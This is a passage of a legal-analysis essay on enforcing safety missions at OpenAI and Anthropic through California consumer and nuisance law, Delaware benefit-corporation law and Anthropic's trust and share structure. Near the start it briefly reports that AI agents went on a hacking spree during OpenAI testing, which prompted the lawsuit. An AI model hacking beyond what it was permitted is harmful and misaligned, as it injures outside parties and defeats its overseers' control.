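*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives some support for the first point. It notes that testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If OpenAI's monitoring was normal for the industry, a judge may be less likely to call it unfair, but that would not excuse misleading statements about that monitoring.

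The second point is harder to reconcile with the state's account. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, OpenAI may also have broken its promise of "timely information" in paragraph 18 of the memorandum. This is an inference, and OpenAI could reply that the paragraph covers routine supervision, not a contested investigation.

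California Attorney General Bonta restated his case in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). When he announced the recapitalization deal thirteen months earlier, he had said that the concessions he secured ensured "safety will be prioritized", so by his own account they had not done so.

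### Why consumer and nuisance law

Bonta had a charity-law theory available, since he had told OpenAI in 2025 that its charitable mission required safe deployment, but the complaint's first page relies on laws that apply to any business. The reasons can only be inferred, but charity law, benefit-corporation law and general business law have quite different requirements.

| | Unfair competition | Public nuisance | Charity law |
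|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | A serious and unreasonable interference with the public's rights | A breach of the directors' duties or of the charitable purpose |
| Main target | Both companies | Both companies | The Foundation and its directors |
| Money | Penalties for each violation | The cost of removing the danger | Repayment to the charity |
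| Useful order | Stop the practice | Remove the danger | Carry out the purpose; possibly replace directors |

The main reason is probably the difference in what the state must prove. To show that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring, the state can compare the company's public statements with what happened in July, without showing which director knew what. A charity case would have to overcome the business judgment rule, most likely with evidence that directors acted in bad faith, were grossly negligent or consciously ignored warnings. Bonta does accuse OpenAI of disregarding "red flags", but flags that engineers missed would not be enough. The state would need to trace them to the Foundation's board or its Safety and Security Committee.

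The safety-only clause in the Group's certificate has the same problem, because it governs what directors consider. If managers ran the tests without asking the board, the directors may have made no decision to which the clause could apply, even if the state is describing what the clause seems meant to prevent, an "internal culture" that favours growth.

The state's trouble getting evidence makes this worse. Bonta already had the power to demand a charity's records but, according to the complaint, OpenAI did not hand over much. He could have gone to court to enforce the subpoenas and waited. By suing under laws that fit the facts he already had, he could instead start a case in which a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and its staff to testify.

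Consumer and nuisance law also allow a suit against the Group directly, whereas a suit under the memorandum would be against the Foundation alone. The Florida Attorney General's Office also used consumer law when it sued the same two organisations in June 2026 under the state's deceptive-practices statute. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October as part of a consumer protection investigation, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. These laws apply whether or not a company has a charity in its structure, so any AI company that made similar statements could face a similar suit.

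Monetary remedies support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Repaying the Foundation makes sense when someone has taken its assets, but here the main victims were outsiders. A penalty against the business would at least punish the company that did the testing, while a penalty against the Foundation makes less sense because it would come out of funds that the law reserves for the public's benefit.

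None of the three routes is fast. Bonta filed about four months after the July attack and more than six weeks after OpenAI's training pause ended. That is quick for a lawsuit, and a charity case that depended on board minutes and private messages would surely have taken longer to prepare. The state would need a preliminary injunction to stop another dangerous test before trial, whichever law it used.

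The laws Bonta chose also have weaknesses. OpenAI might argue that a research experiment is not a business practice, or that its customers did not rely on its statements about testing. Nuisance is an old doctrine used for problems like pollution and blocked roads, and a judge may hesitate to use it to supervise AI research. An order to test models "safely" would also be too vague to enforce, so the state would have to specify the monitoring it wants. A judge could then face technical questions similar to those in a charity case.

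Charity law still offers a way to change who makes the decisions, which the other two do not. An order about monitoring will not fix the problem if the cause is a board that mostly oversees itself.

Bonta can still try a charity claim because he reserved his rights in the memorandum. The Unfair Competition Law may even let him combine the two approaches, since an "unlawful" practice can include a violation of another law, and a breach of charity law might qualify. If documents from the present case show that directors let risky tests continue in order to protect revenue, he would have the evidence a charity claim needs. California's ten-year limit would give him until about July 2036 to bring it.

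## What Delaware law asks of a benefit corporation, and which stockholders can enforce it

California can still add a charity claim to its suit because a charity controls OpenAI. Anthropic has no controlling charity, so its legal mission depends on Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs), in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporate code. Stockholders can sue over the mission if they own enough shares. The minimum was about $19 billion worth before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and it is now $2 million worth. Directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest are still very likely to win such a suit.

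### A named benefit and a three-way balance

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than the stockholders qualifies, and so does a "reduction of negative effects". A company could therefore name preventing AI disasters as its benefit.

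Anthropic's stated benefit is broader. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. The word "responsible" is about how the company builds AI, so it gives a safety plaintiff a slightly stronger basis for a claim than OpenAI's mission, which mentions only the result. But Anthropic has changed the wording before. Its 2021 certificate, quoted in Willison (2026), promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

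Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the named benefit. It doesn't rank the three or set a minimum weight for any of them, so a board that gives profit a great deal of weight and the public a little can still say that it balanced them.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider workers or the public only as a means to increase the company's value for its stockholders, while PBC directors may treat the public's interests as ends in themselves. In most other respects, under section 361, a PBC follows the same law as any other corporation.

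Section 363 prohibits a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, so the OpenAI Foundation could not simply merge into the business it controls.

### How the law protects directors

Under section 365(b), a director who makes a balancing decision "will be deemed to satisfy" the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If the decision meets these conditions, there is no breach, whereas the business judgment rule gives similar protection as a presumption that a plaintiff can try to rebut.

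Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. So even a director whose shares are worth a fortune can usually vote for a profitable release and still count as disinterested.

Under the same subsection, if directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance, a court does not treat that failure as bad faith or disloyalty when it decides whether the certificate excuses them from paying damages. A company can opt out of this rule in its certificate. Opting out would be one of the easiest ways for an AI developer to show that it wants stockholders to be able to enforce its mission.

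Under Section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to a person merely because the company's named benefit concerns that person or its conduct affects them. Anthropic's named benefit is the long-term benefit of humanity. If a criminal used its models to attack a hospital, the patients could not sue the directors for neglecting that benefit. They would need another legal ground, such as negligence by the company.

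### The first ruling on PBC directors' duties

Delaware authorised PBCs in 2013, but no court there ruled directly on their directors' duties until July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The ruling came in a dispute about money, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

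MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two investment funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its shares offered new financing. Their terms let them convert the old debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 at the last funding round in 2021. The deal would leave them with nearly 85% of the company. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

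The stockholders who sued owned almost 30% of MPower. They argued that the committee should have searched harder for a better offer, citing *Revlon*, a 1986 decision that requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether a court should examine the sale of a PBC more strictly than an everyday decision. He dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not overcome section 365(b).

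Cook treated the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as the test for corporate waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower got its loan, and an AI company that released a dangerous model would get revenue, so even a reckless release could pass. A later judge might find the waste test too narrow for a decision that puts lives at risk, since it comes from cases about one-sided bargains.

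Cook also held that plaintiffs who call a PBC's board uninformed must allege facts about all three interests, but the MPower investors had complained only about price. An AI company sued over safety might cite this rule and argue that its directors had studied the finances carefully, even if they ignored the safety test results. I doubt a court would accept that, because directors who know nothing about one of the three interests can hardly have balanced them.

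The plaintiffs eventually argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but this was not in their complaint, and they had no facts to support it. Cook said a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith if directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. But he thought section 365(c) would probably protect disinterested directors from damages even then.

The two funds also won, because a party cannot be liable for aiding a breach that the law deems not to have happened. An investor who pressed an AI company to release a model early would have the same defence if section 365(b) protected the directors.

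Simmerman and colleagues, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, concluded that a board acting on an informed, disinterested and rational basis "should have significant protection and flexibility". Their firm has an interest in the subject because it advised Anthropic on its listing, but the ruling supports their conclusion.

### The report to stockholders

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects (section 366). The statement must cover:

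- the board's objectives
- the standards it adopted to measure progress
- factual information on the results, based on those standards
- an assessment of how well the company did.

The directors choose the objectives and the standards, so they largely decide how their own performance is judged. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly complained that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. A PBC need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

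A company could also release several generations of AI models in the two years between statements. A statement would help a plaintiff most if the board had adopted a definite safety standard, such as completing certain tests before every release, and the company then had to report missing it.

### Who owns enough to sue

Under Section 367, the plaintiffs in any suit to enforce the balancing duty must own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national securities exchange, they need only 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Several stockholders can combine their holdings to reach either threshold.

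Two per cent of a company worth $100 million is $2 million, so the dollar figure is the easier test for any listed PBC worth more than that. For the largest AI companies the difference is enormous:

| Company | Value or share price | Minimum holding to sue |
|---|---|---|
| A small listed PBC | $50 million | 2%, or $1 million |
| OpenAI Group, unlisted | About $500 billion in October 2025 | 2%, or about $10 billion |
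| Anthropic before listing | $965 billion | 2%, or about $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at its offer price | $83 a share | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |

The $965 billion valuation comes from a May 2026 funding round that raised $65 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). A stockholder would have needed a stake worth nearly a third of the amount raised. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each could meet the requirement together. If the share price doubled, half as many shares would be enough.

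Listing therefore lets pension funds, charities and employees with large shareholdings bring a case that only a few investors could have brought before, but they would still have to meet the same test under section 365.

The Foundation and Microsoft each owned more than a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares at the time of the recapitalization, well above 2%. The Foundation has less reason to sue because it can replace the directors instead.

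Even the threshold for listed companies is stricter than the usual rule. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that section 327, which governs derivative suits in general, sets no minimum holding. An older version of section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, so a stockholder below the threshold could argue that they were still able to sue directly. The current version rules out that argument by covering "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

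The threshold applies only to suits about balancing. A stockholder with one share might still sue over self-dealing or over an explicit term of the certificate, such as OpenAI's requirement that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The company would probably reply that such a claim is really about balancing, so the threshold applies.

### What a safety-minded stockholder would face

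Suppose Anthropic's directors learned that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and released it after adding safeguards that some of their own experts considered inadequate. A fund with $5 million in shares could sue, but section 365(b) would probably defeat the claim unless the directors had ignored the evidence or had a conflict of interest.

The fund must also have owned shares at the time of the decision it challenges. This requirement comes from section 327, and section 367 leaves it in place along with the other conditions for derivative suits. An activist who bought stock after reading about the release could not bring a derivative suit over it.

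The fund would then need evidence. Section 220 gives stockholders a right to inspect company records for a proper purpose, though the MPower plaintiffs never tried to use it. Since Delaware amended section 220 in March 2025, this right has covered mainly formal documents such as board minutes, papers prepared for the board and financial statements. To get more, a stockholder must show a compelling need and offer clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. At this stage, the fund usually could not get internal messages in which engineers warn that a test went badly, unless someone had put them before the board.

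Boards also know that outsiders may read their minutes. After the MPower ruling, the law firm Akerman advised PBCs to "create evidence of balancing" by recording their discussion of all three interests. That advice may encourage directors to have the discussion, but it also means the documents a stockholder can most easily get are the ones lawyers prepared with a lawsuit in mind.

If the certificate excuses directors from damages, the fund could still ask for an injunction, because such clauses cover only monetary damages. An injunction would be more useful for safety, but the plaintiff must get it quickly. The MPower investors asked for a fast schedule, and the court refused about two weeks after they sued. It dismissed their case almost a year later.

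Most people with $2 million in an AI company also want it to make money. They may care about a disaster that would ruin the company, but the balancing duty protects their financial interests too, and they could use it to claim that directors had been too cautious. Listing the company's shares may well bring more suits from investors who want faster releases than from those who want slower ones. Section 365(b) would protect a cautious board against those suits just as it protects a reckless one.

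### Giving up the status

Delaware originally let a PBC give up that status only if the holders of two-thirds of its stock agreed. In 2020 the state dropped the supermajority requirement both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains. The ordinary rule for amending a certificate now applies, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote must approve it. A company can require a higher vote in its certificate.

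A simple-majority requirement gives weak protection if one group holds most of the votes. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters through a special share, so under the default rule they could decide the stockholder vote on their own.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how quietly a private company can give up its benefit status. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported that, according to state records, xAI had ended that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own mission. The public found out more than a year after the change, far too late to object before it happened.

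Anthropic couldn't do this as quietly, because a listed company has to send its stockholders public documents about such a change. The rest of the public could read those documents but would have no vote. A company could also keep the status and reword its stated public benefit, as Anthropic already has, or choose a benefit so vague that almost any product would serve it.

### The attorney general's limited role

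A PBC is not a charity, so Delaware's attorney general does not represent the public as its beneficiary. Sections 361 to 368 give the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing duty. Section 367 may even bar the attorney general from suing, since it prohibits "any action" to enforce the duty by plaintiffs who do not own enough shares and makes no exception for public officials.

The attorney general can, however, ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter under section 284 of the corporate code for abusing, misusing or not using its corporate powers. An attorney general might argue that a company abused the privilege of being a PBC by ignoring its public benefit. No attorney general appears to have tried this against a PBC.

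The remedy also makes section 284 a poor tool for AI safety. Revoking a charter ends the corporation, so a court is likely to want proof of serious and persistent abuse, and one bad release would probably not be enough. If the court did revoke the charter, a new owner would have to take over the company's models and might be no more careful. The threat of revocation might help an attorney general negotiate, but a company could reasonably doubt that the state would carry it out against one of the most valuable businesses in the country.

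An attorney general can still sue a PBC under consumer law, as California's sued OpenAI.

### Whether the form is worth having

In a 2021 paper, *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the purposes that leading PBCs had written into their charters and found most of them too vague and aspirational to have much legal force. They also argued that the PBC form leaves control with stockholders, much as in an ordinary company. On this view, a company can earn goodwill by calling itself a PBC without accepting much constraint.

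The MPower ruling gives the sceptics more support. The plaintiffs owned far more stock than section 367 requires, and they still lost before they could question any director under oath. But the case is a poor test of whether the benefit-corporation form protects the public, because the plaintiffs were suing over the price of shares.

Defenders of the form focus more on the freedom it gives directors who want to do the right thing. In a 2014 article that Cook cites, Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued that PBC status frees a board from having to sell the company to the highest bidder and lets it consider which buyer would be the most responsible steward. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave ABC News the example of Twitter. Even if its directors distrusted Musk, he said, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would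 have breached their duties. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have weighed other considerations.

This freedom could matter a great deal to an AI company. If a buyer offered a huge premium but planned to cut the safety team, a PBC's board could refuse. PBC directors can also say openly that they are giving up profit for the public's sake. By contrast, in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a defence that Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, the controlling stockholders of the online classified-advertising company Craigslist, had adopted to preserve its public-service culture, ruling that they could not openly pursue that culture at the expense of the company's value to its stockholders.

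Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend an everyday safety decision, such as a three-month delay, by saying that a disaster would damage the business, and the business judgment rule would protect them. The PBC form makes more of a difference when caution clearly loses money even in the long run, as with a decision never to sell a profitable but dangerous model.

I agree with defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) that the form gives directors freedom to pursue a mission, but I find the sceptics more convincing about whether it can force a company to do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the PBC form "allows" directors to pursue the mission alongside profit. The statute requires them to balance the two, but courts will rarely question the balance they strike, so "allows" is close to how the duty works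 in practice. Whether Anthropic uses that freedom for safety therefore depends heavily on who chooses its directors.

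## Anthropic: a benefit corporation with a trust and founder control

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. On paper, the Trust can therefore decide who runs Anthropic, but the founders can apparently overrule it if employees vote with them. The public has no part in this arrangement and, as far as the published accounts show, neither does an attorney general.

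### The purpose in the charter

On the cover of its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic describes its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's "long-term benefit". The clause sets no standard for what counts as responsible. It doesn't mention testing, safeguards or any danger serious enough to stop a release, and it doesn't specify how far ahead "long-term" extends.

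Directors could use these words to defend nearly opposite decisions. A director who wanted to delay a model could stress "responsible", while one who wanted to release it could argue that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, made that argument on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. OpenAI has made much the same argument about its own mission.

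"Maintenance" may be the most useful word in Anthropic's purpose clause for a plaintiff suing over safety, because it suggests that the company's responsibility continues after a model's release. No court has interpreted the clause, but a stockholder could argue that Anthropic had neglected part of its purpose if it stopped watching for misuse of a model it had already sold.

### How the Trust works

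The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead of particular people. The Trust's aim matches Anthropic's own. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the Trust must ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects.

The trustees therefore also have a balancing duty. If they dismissed a director merely for giving some weight to profit, stockholders could accuse them of ignoring the Trust's purpose. OpenAI Group's certificate is stricter because it allows directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.

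Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that they do so by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and that trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who is inactive, but also one who causes trouble.

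Four people held seats on the Trust in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). They were Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own no shares, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee.

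None of the four is known mainly for AI safety work. The founding trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a body might notice a conflict of interest sooner than it would notice that a set of model tests was too easy.

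### What the Trust can do

The Trust's main power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Since February 2026, the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven.

Trustees may also ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

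Anthropic must also warn the Trust before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees would probably be told before Anthropic handed a powerful model to another company, but it is less clear that they would get formal notice before it released a dangerous model to its own customers. They might have to learn of that plan from a director, or know enough to ask.

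Even then the trustees could not forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its prospectus, denies that they have authority over daily management or strategy. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) had described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Both descriptions can be accurate if the check works through the choice of directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, went further, saying the Trust could block major decisions. It appeared four days before Anthropic made the trust agreement public, and the blocking power may be no more than the votes of the Trust's directors.

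Those directors have not always been a majority of the sitting directors. On the prospectus cover, Anthropic says they make up a majority of the "authorized" board, which includes empty seats. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For about five months, then, the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The certificate in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The Trust could have ended the even split at any time by appointing a replacement.

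According to Zinner, filling one of the Trust's four board seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from someone outside the Trust, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

The trustees might themselves neglect the mission. As Morley, Berger and Simmerman described the agreement in 2023, two kinds of plaintiff can enforce the Trust: Anthropic itself, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

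Neither Anthropic itself nor its large, long-standing investors are naturally inclined to sue to protect safety. Anthropic's board would have to approve a suit by the company, and the trustees elect most of the board. The investors are independent of the trustees, but they seem likelier to complain of too much caution than too little.

An attorney general could sue if the Long-Term Benefit Trust were a charitable trust, but a trust is generally charitable only if all its aims are, and this one also protects stockholders' financial interests. An attorney general could still argue that the long-term benefit of humanity is a charitable aim, but would have to persuade a court to extend charity law to a trust that mainly exists to elect a company's directors. Members of the public have no stated right to sue either. The OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are both supposed to benefit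 humanity, but only the Foundation has a public official whose job is to represent humanity's interest in it.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). The offering closed on 20 November after the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026).

The public can buy only one of the five classes of common stock that Anthropic set out in its October prospectus:

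| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
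| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including for the other directors | No |

The Class F share gives the founders control that doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own, so issuing new shares cannot dilute it. Each co-founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which they can do without losing any of the 50.1%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. While they keep those shares and vote together, their majority is therefore somewhat larger than 50.1%.

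The founders can use the Class F share only if most of them agree on how to vote it. Otherwise, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock, which lets ordinary investors decide the outcome. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. Class A holders would then fill the three board seats that the founders had filled. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

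The founders and the Trust can block each other on some questions. The founders have enough votes to approve giving up Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, but the board must propose that change first, and the Trust elects most of the board. A proposal would need support from at least one director elected by the Trust, unless vacancies or the tie-breaking rule gave the other directors control.

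Outside investors have much less influence. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, but neither stake carried general voting rights. Seven companies, most of them suppliers of chips or computing capacity, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the listing. The lack of votes protects the board from an investor revolt, although suppliers still have contractual rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing.

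Two of Anthropic's charitable stockholders have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote their shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). They therefore cannot vote against him, even though charities might seem the stockholders most likely to press for safety. They may still be able to sue, because the right to bring a claim is separate from the right to vote a share.

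### Who can overrule the Trust

The answer has changed since 2023, so older accounts can mislead.

That year Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors explained that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right the first time. The company had no Class E or Class F stock then, so investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders held the override power together.

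*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, criticized Anthropic for not showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, examined the company's charter and found that amending it to modify the Trust required the approval of at least 75% of the board as well as a special stockholder vote.

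That second condition would have been a strong protection once the Trust had its majority. On a board of seven, a 75% vote requires six directors, so stockholders would have needed the support of at least three of the four whom the Trust elects. But the condition applied to changes in the charter, and an override in the trust agreement could have bypassed it.

By 7 October 2026, according to loops, the charter gave stockholders no way to override the Trust. The Trust's Class T stock could be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes consented. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic publicly filed that agreement on 26 October, along with an agreement among the founders.

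Two days later Mowshowitz wrote that, as he reads the filing, the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". If he is right, Anthropic has moved the power to override the Trust from its investors to its founders and employees. Class E stock seems to be the means. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employees would get special stock to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E as carrying votes on specified protections.

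Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give the share of the employee vote that the founders need. Popular founders could probably win a bare majority in a dispute with trustees whom most staff have never met, but if they need two-thirds, a determined third of the staff could protect the Trust.

Employees may be better guardians of the mission than investors. Many of them understand the models, and some would see a dangerous test result before any trustee did. But they also have their own interests to protect. Employees who own ordinary shares would lose money if the Trust's directors held back a profitable model, and OpenAI's staff helped force its board to take Sam Altman back in 2023. Anthropic's employees also lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so someone who left for a rival over safety would lose their vote.

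Some kind of override is arguably justified, since trustees can make mistakes too. But a founder–employee override limits what the Trust can do when the Trust seems most needed. Suppose the trustees replaced several directors to stop a release that the founders and most of the staff supported. The founders could respond by changing the Trust, and whether the new directors had time to act would depend on how quickly the founders could do so.

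### What Anthropic tells investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns Class A stockholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, and reminds them of the directors' balancing duty. The reminder helps a cautious board, because a stockholder who bought at $83 can hardly claim to have expected a company run only for profit.

Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found the document as a whole less frank. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

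He drew two more specific conclusions that bear on how much profit Anthropic would give up. He concluded that it will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also concluded that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A stockholder who said that the mission required Anthropic to slow down alone would be asking for something the company had told investors it would not do.

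That position is defensible, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued. But it means the legal purpose does little to slow the race between AI developers, since directors could justify almost any release by pointing to what a competitor was about to do.

Anthropic's finances also affect how cautious it can be. It has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due.

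The listing relieved the pressure for a while, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. It could probably survive delaying one model by several months, but a long halt would be much harder to sustain. Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's promised financing remained after the listing, subject to conditions. Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, so a fall in sales might put that money at risk too.

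When Anthropic amended the prospectus at the start of November, it added text about AI safety. Statements in a prospectus carry a legal risk that the charter's purpose clause does not, because investors can sue under federal securities law if the prospectus was misleading on an important point. But such suits are for investors who lost money. A company can also reduce the risk by warning that it may revise its safety policies, because a later revision would then be unlikely to make the original statement misleading.

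### Who judges the public benefit

Delaware lets a benefit corporation set its own goals, and Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* lists five:

- solving the technical problems of AI safety
- making safe practice universal, with the law behind it
- strengthening democracy and global stability
- expanding prosperity
- sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

All five are worthwhile, but they describe the state of the world more than the company's conduct. AI safety could remain unsolved in 2030 even if Anthropic had behaved responsibly, and a company could make progress on prosperity while skimping on testing.

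Anthropic promises to publish a public benefit report every year, which is more often than Delaware law requires. In her foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, says of its claim to have made progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary from the Trust, which gives the trustees a public platform, and open criticism from them would embarrass the company. But the trustees depend on Anthropic for most of what they know, so their commentary is a poor substitute for an independent audit.

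Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a different worry, telling ABC News that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A board can therefore be honest and still judge its own company generously.

### The case for the Trust and its record so far

In defending its structure, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that benefit-corporation law lets directors weigh the public interest but leaves them answerable only to stockholders. People harmed by an AI disaster may never have dealt with Anthropic, and so could not have bargained for protection. The Trust is meant to act as "a different kind of stockholder", one that can dismiss directors but does not have to worry about the share price. Anthropic said the Trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders check new models for catastrophic risks instead of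 hurrying to be first to market.

Courts will rarely enforce Delaware's balancing duty, and the Trust is a sensible answer to that problem. A trustee who thinks a director is reckless doesn't need to prove a breach, overcome a legal presumption or wait for a trial. In principle the Trust can act before a release, whereas a lawsuit would almost certainly come too late.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the Trust has quietly made Anthropic more careful or has simply agreed with it. The Trust has filled board seats, most recently appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. There appears to be no public example of the Trust removing a director, or of the directors it appointed stopping or delaying a model against management's wishes. Such a dispute might stay private, and Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday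 decisions.

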